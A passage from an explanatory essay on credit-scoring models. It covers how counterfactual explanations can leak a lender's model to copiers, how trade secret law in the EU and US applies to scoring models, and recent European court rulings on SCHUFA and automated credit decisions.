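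Oksuz and colleagues found that an explanation helps a copier only if it preserves the information that the copying method uses, so a more detailed explanation doesn't always leak more. For instance, explanations that score single pixels were useless to one method that worked well on tables of personal data. Copying can also take a very large number of queries. In one of the studies they survey, a copier who had no suitable pictures used gradients to copy an image classifier, and needed 2.5 million queries to reach 81% accuracy. That was an eighth of the number needed without gradients, but far more than the number of explanations any applicant would receive.

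### Why the remedies for discretion leak

A lender has the most discretion when it picks one explanation and the applicant sees nothing else. The proposed remedies all show the applicant more, in the form most useful to someone trying to copy the model.

The simplest remedy is to send several different counterfactuals. Aïvodji and colleagues had their software return three, five or seven per query, and fidelity rose with the number. It also generally rose when they gave more weight to variety and closeness. This is hard to avoid because variety helps applicants and copiers for the same reason. Two suggestions that barely differ give an applicant no real choice and a copier almost no new information. If the example lender suggests a raise, a longer stay in the job or paying off a debt, the applicant gets a useful choice and a copier gets three independent points on the lender's boundary.

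An interactive tool can reveal more of the model. Barocas and colleagues mention the score simulator that the US company Credit Karma offers its users. If the example lender offered one that showed the score, the applicant could add $1,000 of income and see the score rise by 2, add a year and see it rise by 5, then add $1,000 of debt and see it fall by 1. If the simulator showed only "accepted" or "refused", she would have to go back to halving the range, which takes minutes.

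Asking applicants about their preferences can also reveal the model, because a copier can lie. A copier who claims to be unable to earn more will get the counterfactual about debt, and one who also claims to be unable to pay off debt will get the one about tenure. With the original suggestion, the copier then has three points. Barocas and colleagues count this approach among those that risk revealing the model. Huang and Grote's proposal to let people test changes of their own choosing has the same problem, which is one reason to limit the number of tests.

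The example lender cannot let a refused applicant work out every true explanation of her refusal without giving away its whole model. If she lacks any part of the model, she cannot be sure that she has seen every explanation.

Explanations give away a smaller share of a larger model, because she needs to see only the options within her own reach. If she can change three of the inputs in the tree with ten inputs and three cut values on each, her options fill at most 64 of the 1,048,576 boxes. A tool that let her explore all of them would expose less than a hundredth of one per cent of the tree. To copy the most complicated possible tree exactly, someone would need to combine the sessions of 16,384 people, one for each combination of the other seven inputs. A rough copy takes far less data, and the experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues used only a few hundred queries. Still, the conflict between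 choice and secrecy is sharpest for small models, which are also the easiest to explain in full.

### From the laboratory to the refusal letter

The experiments give the copier advantages that a loan applicant lacks. A program can submit a thousand invented people to an online service in a few minutes. With a lender that checks identities and payslips, the copier would need a thousand applications, and the lender has to explain only its refusals. The 250 queries in the study by Aïvodji and colleagues would correspond to at least 250 people with different records. A lender whose website gives instant answers for any figures a visitor types in is much closer to the experimental conditions.

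Such a lender could limit the number of queries or look for suspicious patterns. Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that monitoring would stop their method. It needs only a few hundred queries, which look like ordinary requests, and the copier can send them all at once without adapting them to earlier answers. A copier could also spread them across several accounts. Limits work better if each account belongs to a verified person, but they can't protect a model that can be copied from three letters.

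Real applicants could also pool their letters, perhaps through a consumer organisation. They couldn't choose their records, but the records could still be informative. Otto and colleagues show how to work out, from any set of known decisions by a linear model, which other decisions are already certain. Suppose the example lender accepts a woman who earns $50,000, has four years in her job and owes $10,000. The refused applicant has the same debt but $10,000 less income and two years less tenure. Someone with the same debt, $30,000 of income and a brand-new job is on the straight line that runs from her through the refused applicant, further along, so the applicants can tell without asking that the lender must refuse him too.

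The biggest obstacle to pooling is probably that applicants don't know what to compare. In the experiments the copier has a complete list of the inputs, but a letter names only one or two, and the lender may take the others from a credit file that the applicant has never seen. If the lender used a hundred criteria, the pooled letters would contain contradictions that the group couldn't explain. Retraining the model would add more contradictions, because letters sent before and after the change would reflect different boundaries.

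Copying a model's boundary also doesn't usually expose its training data. Nobody can work out from the example lender's five numbers who repaid. But some models store training examples and use them to make predictions. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a model of this kind and recovered recognisable images of the handwritten digits it contained.

Explanations can leak personal data even if no one copies the model. An attacker can measure how far a person's record is from its counterfactual and use that distance to guess whether the record was in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues report that on a dataset of home-equity loans, one such method identified about 5% of the people whose records were in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It did little better than chance on several other datasets and settings. This is more a risk to borrowers' privacy than to the lender's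 competitive position, and a lender may have to deal with it even if its model isn't valuable.

### What a copy is worth

Gaming a model takes much less information than copying it. If a lender accurately tells an applicant in a single letter that her debt counted against her, she can move the debt into a relative's name before applying again. Hiding the rest of the model makes little difference, except that she may not find out which input is easiest to manipulate.

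A competitor has more use for the whole model. Tramèr and colleagues note that the effort of copying a model doesn't depend on how much data its owner used to train it. A lender learns who repays by making loans, losing money on some of them and waiting, sometimes for years. A copier doesn't have to do any of this. In the experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues, the copy of the credit card model predicted defaults with about 80.5% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for the original, although the copier had no data on whether any customer paid. Such a copy would be worth a lot to a newcomer, but less to an established bank with its own repayment records.

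The thresholds might interest a rival more than the weights. A rival who knows that the example lender charges 18% to everyone between 90 and 99 points can offer those customers 15%. Whether that is profitable depends on how many of them default, which the weights and thresholds don't show. A copy also contains the original's mistakes. The rival would need the lender's repayment records to find them or to update the model when the economy changes, and counterfactuals don't contain those records.

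## Which parts of a model are trade secrets, and what secrecy protects

Trade secret law protects a firm against theft and broken confidences, but not against someone who honestly discovers the same thing. An applicant who works out the example lender's formula from three letters has therefore not stolen it. The law covers only the parts of a model that meet its definition of a trade secret, and some parts meet it much more easily than others.

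### The legal test

*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a trade secret as information that meets three requirements. This was the EU's first common definition, according to Dubey's *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (2026).

The information must be secret, meaning it is not "generally known among or readily accessible to" the people who normally deal with that kind of information. For a credit model, those people are lenders, credit bureaus and firms that build scores. An unusual combination of familiar facts can also be secret.

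To be a trade secret, information must have commercial value because it is secret. The value can be potential. The directive's preamble gives the example of information whose unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's finances or ability to compete. Trivial information does not qualify.

Finally, the holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret, for instance by limiting access to it.

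The definition in *Title 18* of the U.S. Code has similar elements. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others don't know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Until 2016, "others" meant the public. Congress then changed it to people who could profit from the information, which brought the American test closer to the European one. A fact about a model could therefore still be secret among lenders even if thousands of refused applicants knew it. But a lender that had mailed them the fact without asking for confidentiality would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable measures.

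### Losing a secret without a theft

The directive does not give the owner of a trade secret an exclusive right to it. Anyone may discover the same thing independently, or learn it by studying or testing a product they lawfully possess. American law also allows independent discovery and reverse engineering, which means working out how something was made by examining it. Unlike a patent holder, the owner of a trade secret cannot stop a rival who invents the same thing independently.

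If three refused applicants compare their letters and publish the example lender's formula, they have probably done nothing unlawful, because the letters are theirs and they never promised to keep them confidential. Once the formula is published, the lender cannot make it secret again. The formula might even stop being secret before anyone works out the weights, because any rival could readily do so from a few letters.

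Copying a model by deception is harder to defend, because the U.S. Code lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to acquire a secret. A rival that sent the lender a hundred invented applicants would have a much weaker case than one that sent three real applicants. Contracts can also forbid reverse engineering, within limits set by law. A thief cannot defend herself by arguing that she could have found the secret honestly. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses*, an archived guide for US prosecutors, quotes a court that rejected this defence. An employee who left with the lender's five numbers would have to argue that they were no longer secret.

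The directive does not override laws that require firms to disclose information in the public interest, and it treats legally required disclosure as lawful. A firm that owes someone an explanation therefore cannot refuse just because its model qualifies as a trade secret. How much it must reveal depends on the law that creates the duty, and European and American law differ on this.

### The parts of a scoring model

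The two definitions lead to different answers for different parts of the example lender's model, though a court might disagree about some of them.

A model's list of inputs has a weak claim to trade secret protection, because every lender knows that income, time in a job and debt can matter. An unusual list could qualify, since the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model instruction for US juries, allows for trade secrets made up of public information. If a lender discovered that the hour at which people apply predicts whether they repay, that would be valuable. But Regulation B would require the lender to name the factor whenever it was a principal reason for a refusal, and the rejected applicants could tell anyone.

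The case for trade secrecy is much stronger for weights, because a rival could use them immediately. How long they remain secret depends on what the lender discloses in its letters.

The pass mark of 90 means little to someone who doesn't have the weights. The threshold for the 9% loan is more valuable, because a rival could use it to undercut the lender. A lender that advertises its rates by score has already disclosed that threshold.

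The comparison group determines an applicant's principal reasons, and a lender seems to have a weaker trade secret claim to the rule that defines the group than to the group's averages. An example of such a rule is "we compare you with people who narrowly passed". The CFPB's commentary describes two such rules, so a competitor would seem to gain little from learning which one a lender uses. The averages can reveal more. In the earlier table, the near-pass averages add up to exactly 90 points, which is on the decision boundary, so they reveal as much as a counterfactual explanation does. A lender could publish the rule, which can change an applicant's leading reason, without revealing any point on the boundary.

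The case for secrecy is strongest for training data, because a copy of the model doesn't usually expose it. Privacy law may also prevent the lender from publishing its repayment records. A summary of how many borrowers the records cover, and from which years and regions, is much less useful to a rival than the records themselves.

Much of a scoring system's code may be standard software that anyone can download. A firm's own additions can be secret, and copyright separately protects the text of the code against copying. The example lender's code is one line, and only the weights and thresholds in it are sensitive.

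### FICO's published percentages

FICO, the company whose credit scores nearly all US lenders use, publishes figures that look like weights. On its website, FICO gives payment history 35% of a score, amounts owed 30%, length of credit history 15%, and new credit and credit mix 10% each. Consumers who get their score also get the factors that most affected it, in order of influence. *What's in my FICO® Scores?*, a page on the company's consumer site, myFICO, offers a free estimate of a person's score range based on ten questions.

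FICO's business has done well despite these disclosures. Its revenue from scores was $311.6 million in the last quarter of its 2025 financial year, 25% more than a year earlier, mainly because it charged more for the scores used in mortgage lending. The full-year figure was $1.169 billion, according to a transcript of its earnings call on AlphaStreet. dpa-AFX's *Fair Isaac Corporation Reveals Increase In Q4 Profit* (2026) puts the company's latest fourth-quarter profit at about $175 million, also higher than a year before. *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a rival mortgage score that costs 99 cents, but that competition is on price and has no obvious connection with the percentages.

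However, nobody could calculate a score from the percentages, because they are not weights. Each covers a whole category, and myFICO explains that the five categories group many different pieces of data. A consumer booklet from FICO calls the figures approximate, and they describe the population as a whole. *What's in your FICO® score*, a leaflet on WesternU's website, says that a factor's importance depends on the rest of a person's credit report, so it is impossible to state exactly how important any single factor is.

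The same kind of disclosure could expose a smaller model. The example lender's average applicant, with an income of $46,000, three years in her job and $22,000 of debt, gets 92 points for income and 15 for tenure and loses 22 for debt. If the lender published these as shares of all points gained and lost, they would be 71%, 12% and 17%. A rival who knew the averages could divide each share by the matching average to get 1.54, 4 and 0.77. Their ratio is 2 : 5.2 : 1, close in size to the true weights of 2, 5 and −1.

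FICO's experience is therefore good evidence that a firm can publish the rough importance of its inputs and keep its business, but it is weaker evidence about publishing a whole model. FICO told investors that it has more than 230 patents, that 90% of lenders use its score, and that lenders care about a model's long-term stability, so a competitor would need more than a good copy. SCHUFA's points table will be a better test, but it has been public only since March.

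### Four reasons that firms merge

New York City matches pupils to schools using priority rules and random lottery numbers. Officials have justified keeping the process from parents on grounds of both trade secrecy and gaming. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, give this as an example of how decision makers defend secrecy. Each reason concerns different people and different parts of a model, as the example lender shows:

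| Reason for secrecy | Who must not find out | What it covers at the example lender |
|---|---|---|
| Return on investment | Competitors | Weights, thresholds, repayment records |
| Gaming | Applicants who would change an input without becoming better borrowers | At most the weight of debt |
| Security | Fraudsters and thieves | Identity checks and customers' data |
| Avoiding scrutiny | Applicants, regulators, journalists | Error rates, the 9% threshold, how it picks explanations |

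Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure leads to serious gaming only if four conditions are met. The input must be a loose stand-in for what the decision maker wants to know, and people must be able to change it. The change must be worth it to them, and it must improve their result without improving their true eligibility.

At the example lender, debt meets all four conditions, because the refused applicant could move hers into a relative's name. She can't fake time in her job if the lender checks with her employer, and a raise that appears on her payslips is a real improvement. The gaming argument therefore applies to one of the three weights, and hiding that weight wouldn't help much, since most borrowers can guess that debts count against them. Disclosure can also help correct mistakes. If the debt in her file is one she has already paid off, learning that it lowered her score by ten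 points gives her a reason to have it removed.

Accurate measures are usually harder to game. In one of Cofone and Strandburg's examples, a charity wants to hire people devoted to community service. It can safely tell applicants that it looks for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, because hardly anyone without that devotion would do so much to get the job. If it accepted a single ten-hour stint, many people would do one just to qualify, but that would be a poor measure of devotion even if the charity kept it secret.

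The exceptions are measures that work only while the people they target don't know about them. Police who have identified a gang's hideout can tell who belongs to the gang by watching the door, until the gang finds out and moves. A lender's tests for stolen identities may also stop working once people know about them. That is a good reason to hide those tests, but not to hide the weights of a separate credit score.

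Firms don't say they want secrecy to avoid scrutiny, but they can use their stated reasons to hide that aim. For example, hiding the 9% threshold keeps rivals from undercutting the lender, and it also keeps the applicant from learning about a loan that would cost her $900 less. The EU's description of commercial value is broad enough that a firm might try to claim embarrassing facts as trade secrets too, because evidence of discrimination would harm its finances if it came out. The directive limits such claims by protecting people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

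### The case for secrecy

Suppose the example lender learned its weights by lending $10,000 each to 2,000 people, and lost $1.6 million because 160 of them repaid nothing. A rival that can rebuild the formula from a few letters avoids that cost, so it can charge less and take the lender's best customers. Seeing this, fewer lenders would risk money to find out whether people with unusual records repay. Those applicants would find it harder to borrow, even if lenders explained their decisions well.

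The directive's preamble argues that businesses invest in knowledge because they expect a return, and that copying takes away the advantage of having been first. It adds that small and medium-sized firms rely on trade secrets even more than large ones do. This is plausible in lending, where a new lender may have little except its model. Legal protection also lets firms share knowledge with partners, which they might otherwise avoid.

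Patents are a poor substitute for secrecy in protecting a scoring model, because a lender would have to publish what the patent protects and may revise the model's weights every year. Secrecy restricts competitors less than a patent does, since they can still make the same discovery themselves.

A regulator that wrongly lets a firm keep part of its model secret can order disclosure later, but one that wrongly orders publication cannot make the information secret again. This is a strong reason for caution about publishing a model, but a much weaker reason not to show it to a court or regulator that will keep it confidential.

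### Decision makers as agents of the public

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, but has its own interests and knows more about what it is doing. A homeowner who cannot tell whether a roofer did careful work has this problem. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the public has the same problem with decision makers. They also apply this argument to private firms in credit, employment, housing and education, because the law already requires those firms to serve some public aims, such as deciding without discrimination.

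On this account, the problem first arises when a decision maker designs a model. The decision maker may put too little effort into accuracy because outsiders can't tell how much better the model could have been. It may also work harder to avoid mistakes that people notice, such as releasing a defendant who then commits a crime, than less visible ones, such as jailing a defendant unnecessarily.

A decision maker that discloses its model loses money, reputation and freedom of action, while most of the benefits go to other people. Decision makers will therefore tend to overstate the dangers of disclosure. One that wants to hide careless or biased work will cite gaming and trade secrets, just as an honest one would. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that regulators and courts should not take these claims at face value.

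Cofone and Strandburg also doubt that secrecy encourages much innovation here. An agency that builds its own model, or pays a contractor to build one, has already covered the cost. A commercial lender may have collected its repayment records as a by-product of lending. A secret normally lasts only until competitors reverse engineer the product, which Cofone and Strandburg expect to take longer for inventions that cost more to develop. But they think scoring models are extremely difficult or even impossible to reverse engineer, because the results are scattered among thousands of people.

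That is true of a lender that sends only principal reasons, but not of one that sends counterfactual explanations or gives instant quotes online, since a few hundred queries can be enough to copy a model closely. By Cofone and Strandburg's own reasoning, this could count in favour of richer explanations, which would restore the ordinary time limit on secrets. But the limit would no longer have much to do with the amount invested, since three letters expose the example lender's formula whether it cost $1,000 or $1.6 million to develop.

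### Error rates as a first test

Cofone and Strandburg propose distinguishing honest claims of secrecy from self-serving ones by looking at a model's error profile, meaning how often it makes each kind of mistake, and for whom. They count a decision as positive if it benefits the person, so in lending a false positive is a loan to someone who won't repay, and a false negative is a refusal of someone who would have. Publishing these error rates and the share of each group that the model accepts would not reveal the model's weights.

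If a model produces few false positives and few false negatives for every group, Cofone and Strandburg see little sign of a problem and consider the trade secret claim at its strongest. If it produces many of both, there is little innovation worth protecting, and they would usually require extensive disclosure. In the difficult cases in between, they look for uneven errors. A model that is wrong 10% of the time overall could be wrong for 3% of one group and 35% of another. Two groups can also have equal overall error rates but different kinds of errors. This was the complaint about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending. Its overall error rates for Black and white defendants were similar, but it more often wrongly predicted that Black defendants would reoffend and that white defendants would not.

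Marked disparities of this kind would create a rebuttable presumption, so the decision maker would have to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern. It may well have good reasons. Criminal courts accept letting some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones, and a food aid programme may reasonably choose to help some ineligible families rather than turn away hungry ones.

Disclosure would then happen in stages, with different information for different audiences. Error rates and outcomes by group would go to everyone. The next stage might be a general description of the model, the sources of its data or a redacted version of its code. More sensitive material could go only to independent auditors, an expert agency or a court that forbids the parties to share it. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of publishing error rates while showing the code only to regulators.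 They warn that these go-betweens may have interests of their own, so it matters who pays an auditor.

Redaction would not suit every model. If the weights in the example lender's code were blacked out, the code would show only that the score depends on income, tenure and debt.

### Disparities without misconduct

A careful lender can have a bad error profile. Suppose a lender has two groups of 1,000 applicants, and the first group has better credit records on average. In each group, 90% of the people the lender accepts repay, and 50% of those it refuses would have repaid.

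| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 800 | 500 |
| Accepted but did not repay | 80 | 50 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 100 | 250 |
| All errors | 18% | 30% |
| Good borrowers refused | 12% | 36% |

The score means the same thing for both groups, and the lender has neither discriminated on purpose nor neglected its model. But it refuses good borrowers in the second group three times as often as those in the first, so it would face the presumption. Defenders of secrecy can fairly object that the test flags differences between groups as readily as misconduct by lenders.

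The lender could try to rebut the presumption, again without revealing any weights, by showing that people with similar scores repay at similar rates in both groups. But that would not settle whether better data could have identified the 250 good borrowers, and Cofone and Strandburg cite evidence that credit ratings are less precise for some social groups. They think the public, not the lender, should decide how much to spend on reducing such a gap.

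A more serious difficulty is that the lender doesn't know how many refused applicants would have repaid, because it never lent to them. It could find out by lending to a random 100 of them, but if half defaulted on $10,000 loans, it could lose up to $500,000. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a decision maker that can't produce an error profile has failed a minimum standard. This seems harsh on lenders, which lack this information simply because they refused people. Cofone and Strandburg's other answer, that anyone can still compare acceptance rates between groups, is more convincing, although those rates differ here as well.

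Error rates also don't reveal self-dealing in explanations. The example lender could make almost no mistakes about who will repay, in any group, and still tell every refused applicant about the 18% loan and none about the 9% loan. Its claim to secrecy would be among the strongest under Cofone and Strandburg's test. To find the problem, a regulator would need the thresholds for both loans and the lender's rule for choosing explanations, which is to report the nearest change that reaches the lowest passing score. The thresholds have commercial value, so the lender would have a reasonable case for showing them only to the regulator. The rule is probably of no use to a competitor, and the lender could print it in every letter.

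## Europe: courts weigh the secret against the explanation

In the European Union, a firm that wants to keep a trade secret out of an explanation it owes someone has to show the secret to a court or a data protection authority, which decides how much that person may learn. This resembles Cofone and Strandburg's idea of reserving the most sensitive material for a regulator or a court. The EU's highest court set out this procedure in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract. In October 2026, Germany's highest civil court ruled on how much SCHUFA has to explain under the same law.

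### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018. Under Article 15, people can ask an organisation which data it holds about them and what it does with the data. If it makes automated decisions about them, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

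Article 22 defines these decisions as ones that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Blasek (2025), in a conference talk on credit scoring, describes the article as a ban with exceptions. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly agreed, or if EU or national law allows them. It must then offer safeguards, such as letting her state her view, contest the decision and have a human review it.

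The example lender's computer refuses everyone who scores below 90, so Article 22 would apply. If a loan officer instead judged each application, using the score as one piece of evidence among several, the decisions would no longer be solely automated, and applicants could lose their right to an explanation of the score.

Under Recital 63, part of the regulation's preamble, access to personal data should not harm other people's rights, including their trade secrets, but the result should not be "a refusal to provide all information to the data subject". A firm may therefore leave something out to protect a secret, but it may not refuse to provide any information. The recital doesn't specify what the firm may leave out, or who decides.

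For years it was unclear whether credit bureaus had to explain their scores, because they calculate the scores and leave the decisions to others. According to *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026), banks sent rejected customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a non-binding probability and that the bank had decided. In December 2023, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives the score relies heavily on it in deciding whether to deal with the person. In that case, the bureau owes the person the explanation.

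### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading case on what such an explanation must contain, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR because it had neither given the customer meaningful information nor properly explained why it couldn't. That decision was final, but when the customer tried to enforce it, the court handling the enforcement didn't know what the firm had to do and asked the Court of Justice.

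According to the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. The customer must be able to understand which personal data the firm used and how, and to challenge the decision. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation.

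A firm does not meet this duty by sending the customer an algorithm or a detailed description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. People therefore have no claim to the formula as their explanation. The Court reasons that the formula would not help them. This is convincing for a model with thousands of parameters, but it fits the example lender badly, because anyone who can multiply can follow its one-line formula.

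The lender's usual letter, "If your income had been $45,000, you would have received the loan", would probably not meet the Court's standard. It names only one of the three inputs, and the applicant has a right to know which of her data the lender used, including the job tenure she lost by changing jobs. The ruling therefore leaves lenders less discretion over explanations than the American rule, Regulation B, which requires only the principal reasons.

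But if the lender followed the Court's suggestion for all three inputs, she could use the three counterfactuals to calculate its weights and pass mark, which the Court doesn't require it to disclose. A lender with a large model would reveal only a few points on its decision boundary by following the same suggestion.

### Who decides what stays secret

A firm that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret, or someone else's personal data, must hand the information to the competent authority or court. In this confidential review, the authority or court weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access when it would compromise a trade secret.

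Suppose the example lender argues before an authority that giving three counterfactuals would amount to publishing its model. The authority could check that claim in a few minutes. It might then order the lender to name all three inputs, say whether each counted for or against the applicant, and give one counterfactual. The applicant would learn enough to avoid changing jobs, and a rival who saw her letter would learn only one point on the model's decision boundary.

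Confidential review may also weaken accountability. The applicant cannot answer arguments about documents she isn't allowed to see, so only the lender can give the authority a detailed account of the harm from disclosure. The authority also needs to know how easily someone could copy the model, which depends on the type of model, the distance measure and the number of letters in circulation. The lender knows much more about this than a judge who handles one such case a year. An unsure judge can easily side with the lender because the loss of a secret is irreversible.

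The Court of Justice decided who must weigh the trade secret against the explanation but gave no standard for doing so. Two authorities could therefore protect different parts of the same model, and each ruling would settle only one person's request. Few people will go to court over a contract worth €10 a month. Even the Austrian customer, who had won a final decision, had to go back to court to find out what it entitled them to.

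These are good objections to relying on confidential review alone, but without that review the firm would judge its own secrecy claim. An authority that holds the model can at least check whether an explanation is true, and whether the claimed secret is a formula that took years to develop or just an embarrassing fact.

Confidential review is weaker against self-dealing because an authority examines the information that the person has a right to, and that right concerns the decision about her. The lender refused her because she scored less than 90. Its threshold of 100 for the 9% loan did not affect that decision, so the lender could leave the cheaper loan out of the file it gives the authority without concealing anything the authority had asked about.

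### Four claims against SCHUFA

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided four parallel cases against SCHUFA, numbered I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter listing the data it held on them and the scores it had reported to its customers over the previous twelve months. Each score came with a probability that the person would meet their obligations and a risk rating for each type of data.

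*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of these letters, dated 4 October 2023. SCHUFA's estimates of the probability that the man would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% across enquiries by a single bank, and the letter did not explain the difference. The letter also gave him a base score, a general score that SCHUFA calculates for consumers, of 20.22%. He could not tell whether his data, the type of score or SCHUFA's method had changed between the enquiries.

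He asked how SCHUFA had calculated his scores. The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed this part of his claim, but on 7 October 2025 the higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to provide some of the information, including weights. According to Hubrig, the order amounted to an almost general duty to disclose how SCHUFA weights its criteria.

SCHUFA won all four appeals. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden judgments so far as they went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, explains the written judgments. A person can demand an explanation of a score only if that score really determined whether a bank or shop would deal with her, and the Dresden court now has to check this for each score separately. The claimants also have to rewrite two parts of their requests that were too vague.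 The Federal Court of Justice doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the base score, presumably because SCHUFA produces it only for consumers and no bank uses it to make decisions.

SCHUFA nevertheless lost the argument it most needed for the future. It had claimed that explaining how it weights data would reveal a protected algorithm. In January 2014, under the data protection law of the time, the same court had treated SCHUFA's algorithms and weights as trade secrets. Now it rejected the claim in this general form. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. The types are:

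- general data, such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses
- past payment defaults
- credit activity in the previous year, such as applications for credit cards
- use of credit
- length of credit history
- in some cases, address data

SCHUFA's letters already contained a rating for each type, so they mainly lacked SCHUFA's method of combining the ratings. With that method, the man could see whether his rating for, say, credit activity had changed between the enquiry that produced 2.13% and the one that produced 22.43%, and how much any change mattered.

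The court objected to SCHUFA's blanket claim of secrecy. SCHUFA could still argue that a particular detail is secret, but it would then have to submit that detail for confidential review under the procedure from the Austrian case.

The remaining dispute will probably be about how exact the weights have to be. The example lender could tell the applicant that her score consists of 80 points for income, 10 for tenure and −10 for debt. She knows her own figures, so she can divide 80 by 40, 10 by 2 and −10 by 10 to get the three weights. Or the lender could tell her that income counted most, tenure much less, and debt slightly against her. Both statements explain how it weighed her data, but only the second protects its formula. SCHUFA risks less by giving exact numbers, because each of its types combines several facts and a total for the type doesn't show how much each one counted.

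### Proving that the score was decisive

A rejected customer can rarely prove that her credit score decided the outcome, because she doesn't see how the bank makes its decisions. In June 2025 the higher regional court in Nuremberg, in *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (OLG Nürnberg, 2025), placed the whole burden of proof on her. It also relieved the credit bureau from having to supply details, reasoning that the bureau knows as little as she does about how the companies that use its scores decide. This is fair to the bureau, but it means neither party can explain the bank's decision.

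Germany's Federal Court of Justice has made it easier for consumers to show that a score led a bank to refuse them. If SCHUFA sends the bank a score and the refusal follows soon afterwards, courts may presume that the score led to it. Hubrig concludes that people no longer need to obtain a bank's internal documents. Rijo reports that the court named six higher regional courts that had asked too much of consumers. In *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* (vzbv, 2025), vzbv had asked for a broader rule, under which the law would presume in principle that a score was decisive.

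The presumption will sometimes be wrong. A bank that receives a poor score may refuse the loan because the applicant's rent is too high. SCHUFA would then have to do some work to explain a score that did no damage, unless it could show the real reason for the refusal. If the courts err the other way, an applicant refused a loan because of a faulty score never finds out about the fault. That mistake is much worse, so the presumption is sensible even if many banks do look beyond the score.

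### No explanation before a refusal

FAZ's *BGH-Urteil* reports that, under the German ruling, consumers have to show that their score put them at a disadvantage, but courts must not demand too much proof. Someone who is merely curious, or who wants to check her score before applying for a mortgage, has no right under Article 15(1)(h) to know how SCHUFA weighted her data.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, had made the same distinction on 11 June 2026. A consumer asked a credit bureau for information in April 2021, and the data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain its automated decision-making. The first court rejected the bureau's appeal. It found that a mail-order company had looked up the consumer's score in April 2019, and that such companies could automatically refuse payment by instalments or on account after a bad score.

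The bureau then asked the Verwaltungsgerichtshof whether it was enough that the bureau might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision. The judges held that it was not, because the first court had not established that the mail-order company made any particular decision about this consumer, or what effect such a decision had. A possibility of harm was not enough. More than five years after the request, the consumer still had no right to the explanation.

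Both courts can point to the wording of the GDPR, which links the explanation to the decisions covered by Article 22. But Article 15(1)(h) requires the information "at least in those cases", so organisations may owe it in others too.

Hubrig objects that the German ruling turns a right to control one's own data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. She argues that citizens in a democracy should be able to question the systems that govern their lives before those systems exclude them. The objection is strongest for people who have to plan ahead, such as someone thinking of changing jobs. Applying for credit just to be refused and get an explanation could itself affect a person's score, because SCHUFA's data types include recent credit applications.

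The limit could also exclude people who got a worse deal. The Nuremberg court considered whether the person could get the service elsewhere, even on clearly worse terms. If courts applied that test strictly, someone whose score got her a loan at 18% instead of 9% would have suffered no significant harm and could not demand an explanation.

The limit makes secrets easier to keep, because a competitor could collect explanations only from people who had actually been refused, although the Austrian court did not rely on this. But the limit also denies explanations to consumers who have never been refused, most of whom have no interest in copying anything.

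### The score without each fact

Eighteen months before the Federal Court of Justice ruled, a regional court in Bavaria had ordered a much more exact explanation. The judgment, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), shortens the credit bureau's name to "S.", but the description fits SCHUFA. The claimant had applied to many banks for consumer loans of around €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them refused. Some gave no reason, and some mentioned her poor score.

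The court reviewed the list of enquiries with her and found that the score had been decisive in 19 of them, between December 2022 and October 2023. For each, it ordered the bureau to state the score, the stored data behind it, and what the score would have been without each item of data. If several similar items made no difference when left out one at a time, the bureau had to leave them out together and state the result. This rule covers, for example, two overdue accounts that would each be enough to lower the score, but not two different kinds of fact that have the same effect.

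One company had received four different scores on the same day, two calculated for banks and two for mail-order firms. Similar differences between models might explain part of the spread between 2.13% and 22.43% in the other case. An explanation of "the score" may therefore have to cover several models.

The court also awarded the woman €3,000 for feeling powerless because she did not know which of her data counted for or against her. It thought she would probably have been refused the loans even if the bureau had followed the rules. She lost most of her other claims and had to pay three-quarters of the costs.

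The refused applicant at the example lender has 80 points. The Bayreuth order does not specify what happens to a missing figure, and the lender could reasonably treat it as zero or replace it with the average applicant's:

| What the lender leaves out | Score if the missing figure counts as zero | Score with the average applicant's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 92 |
| Years in job | 70 | 85 |
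| Debt | 90 | 68 |

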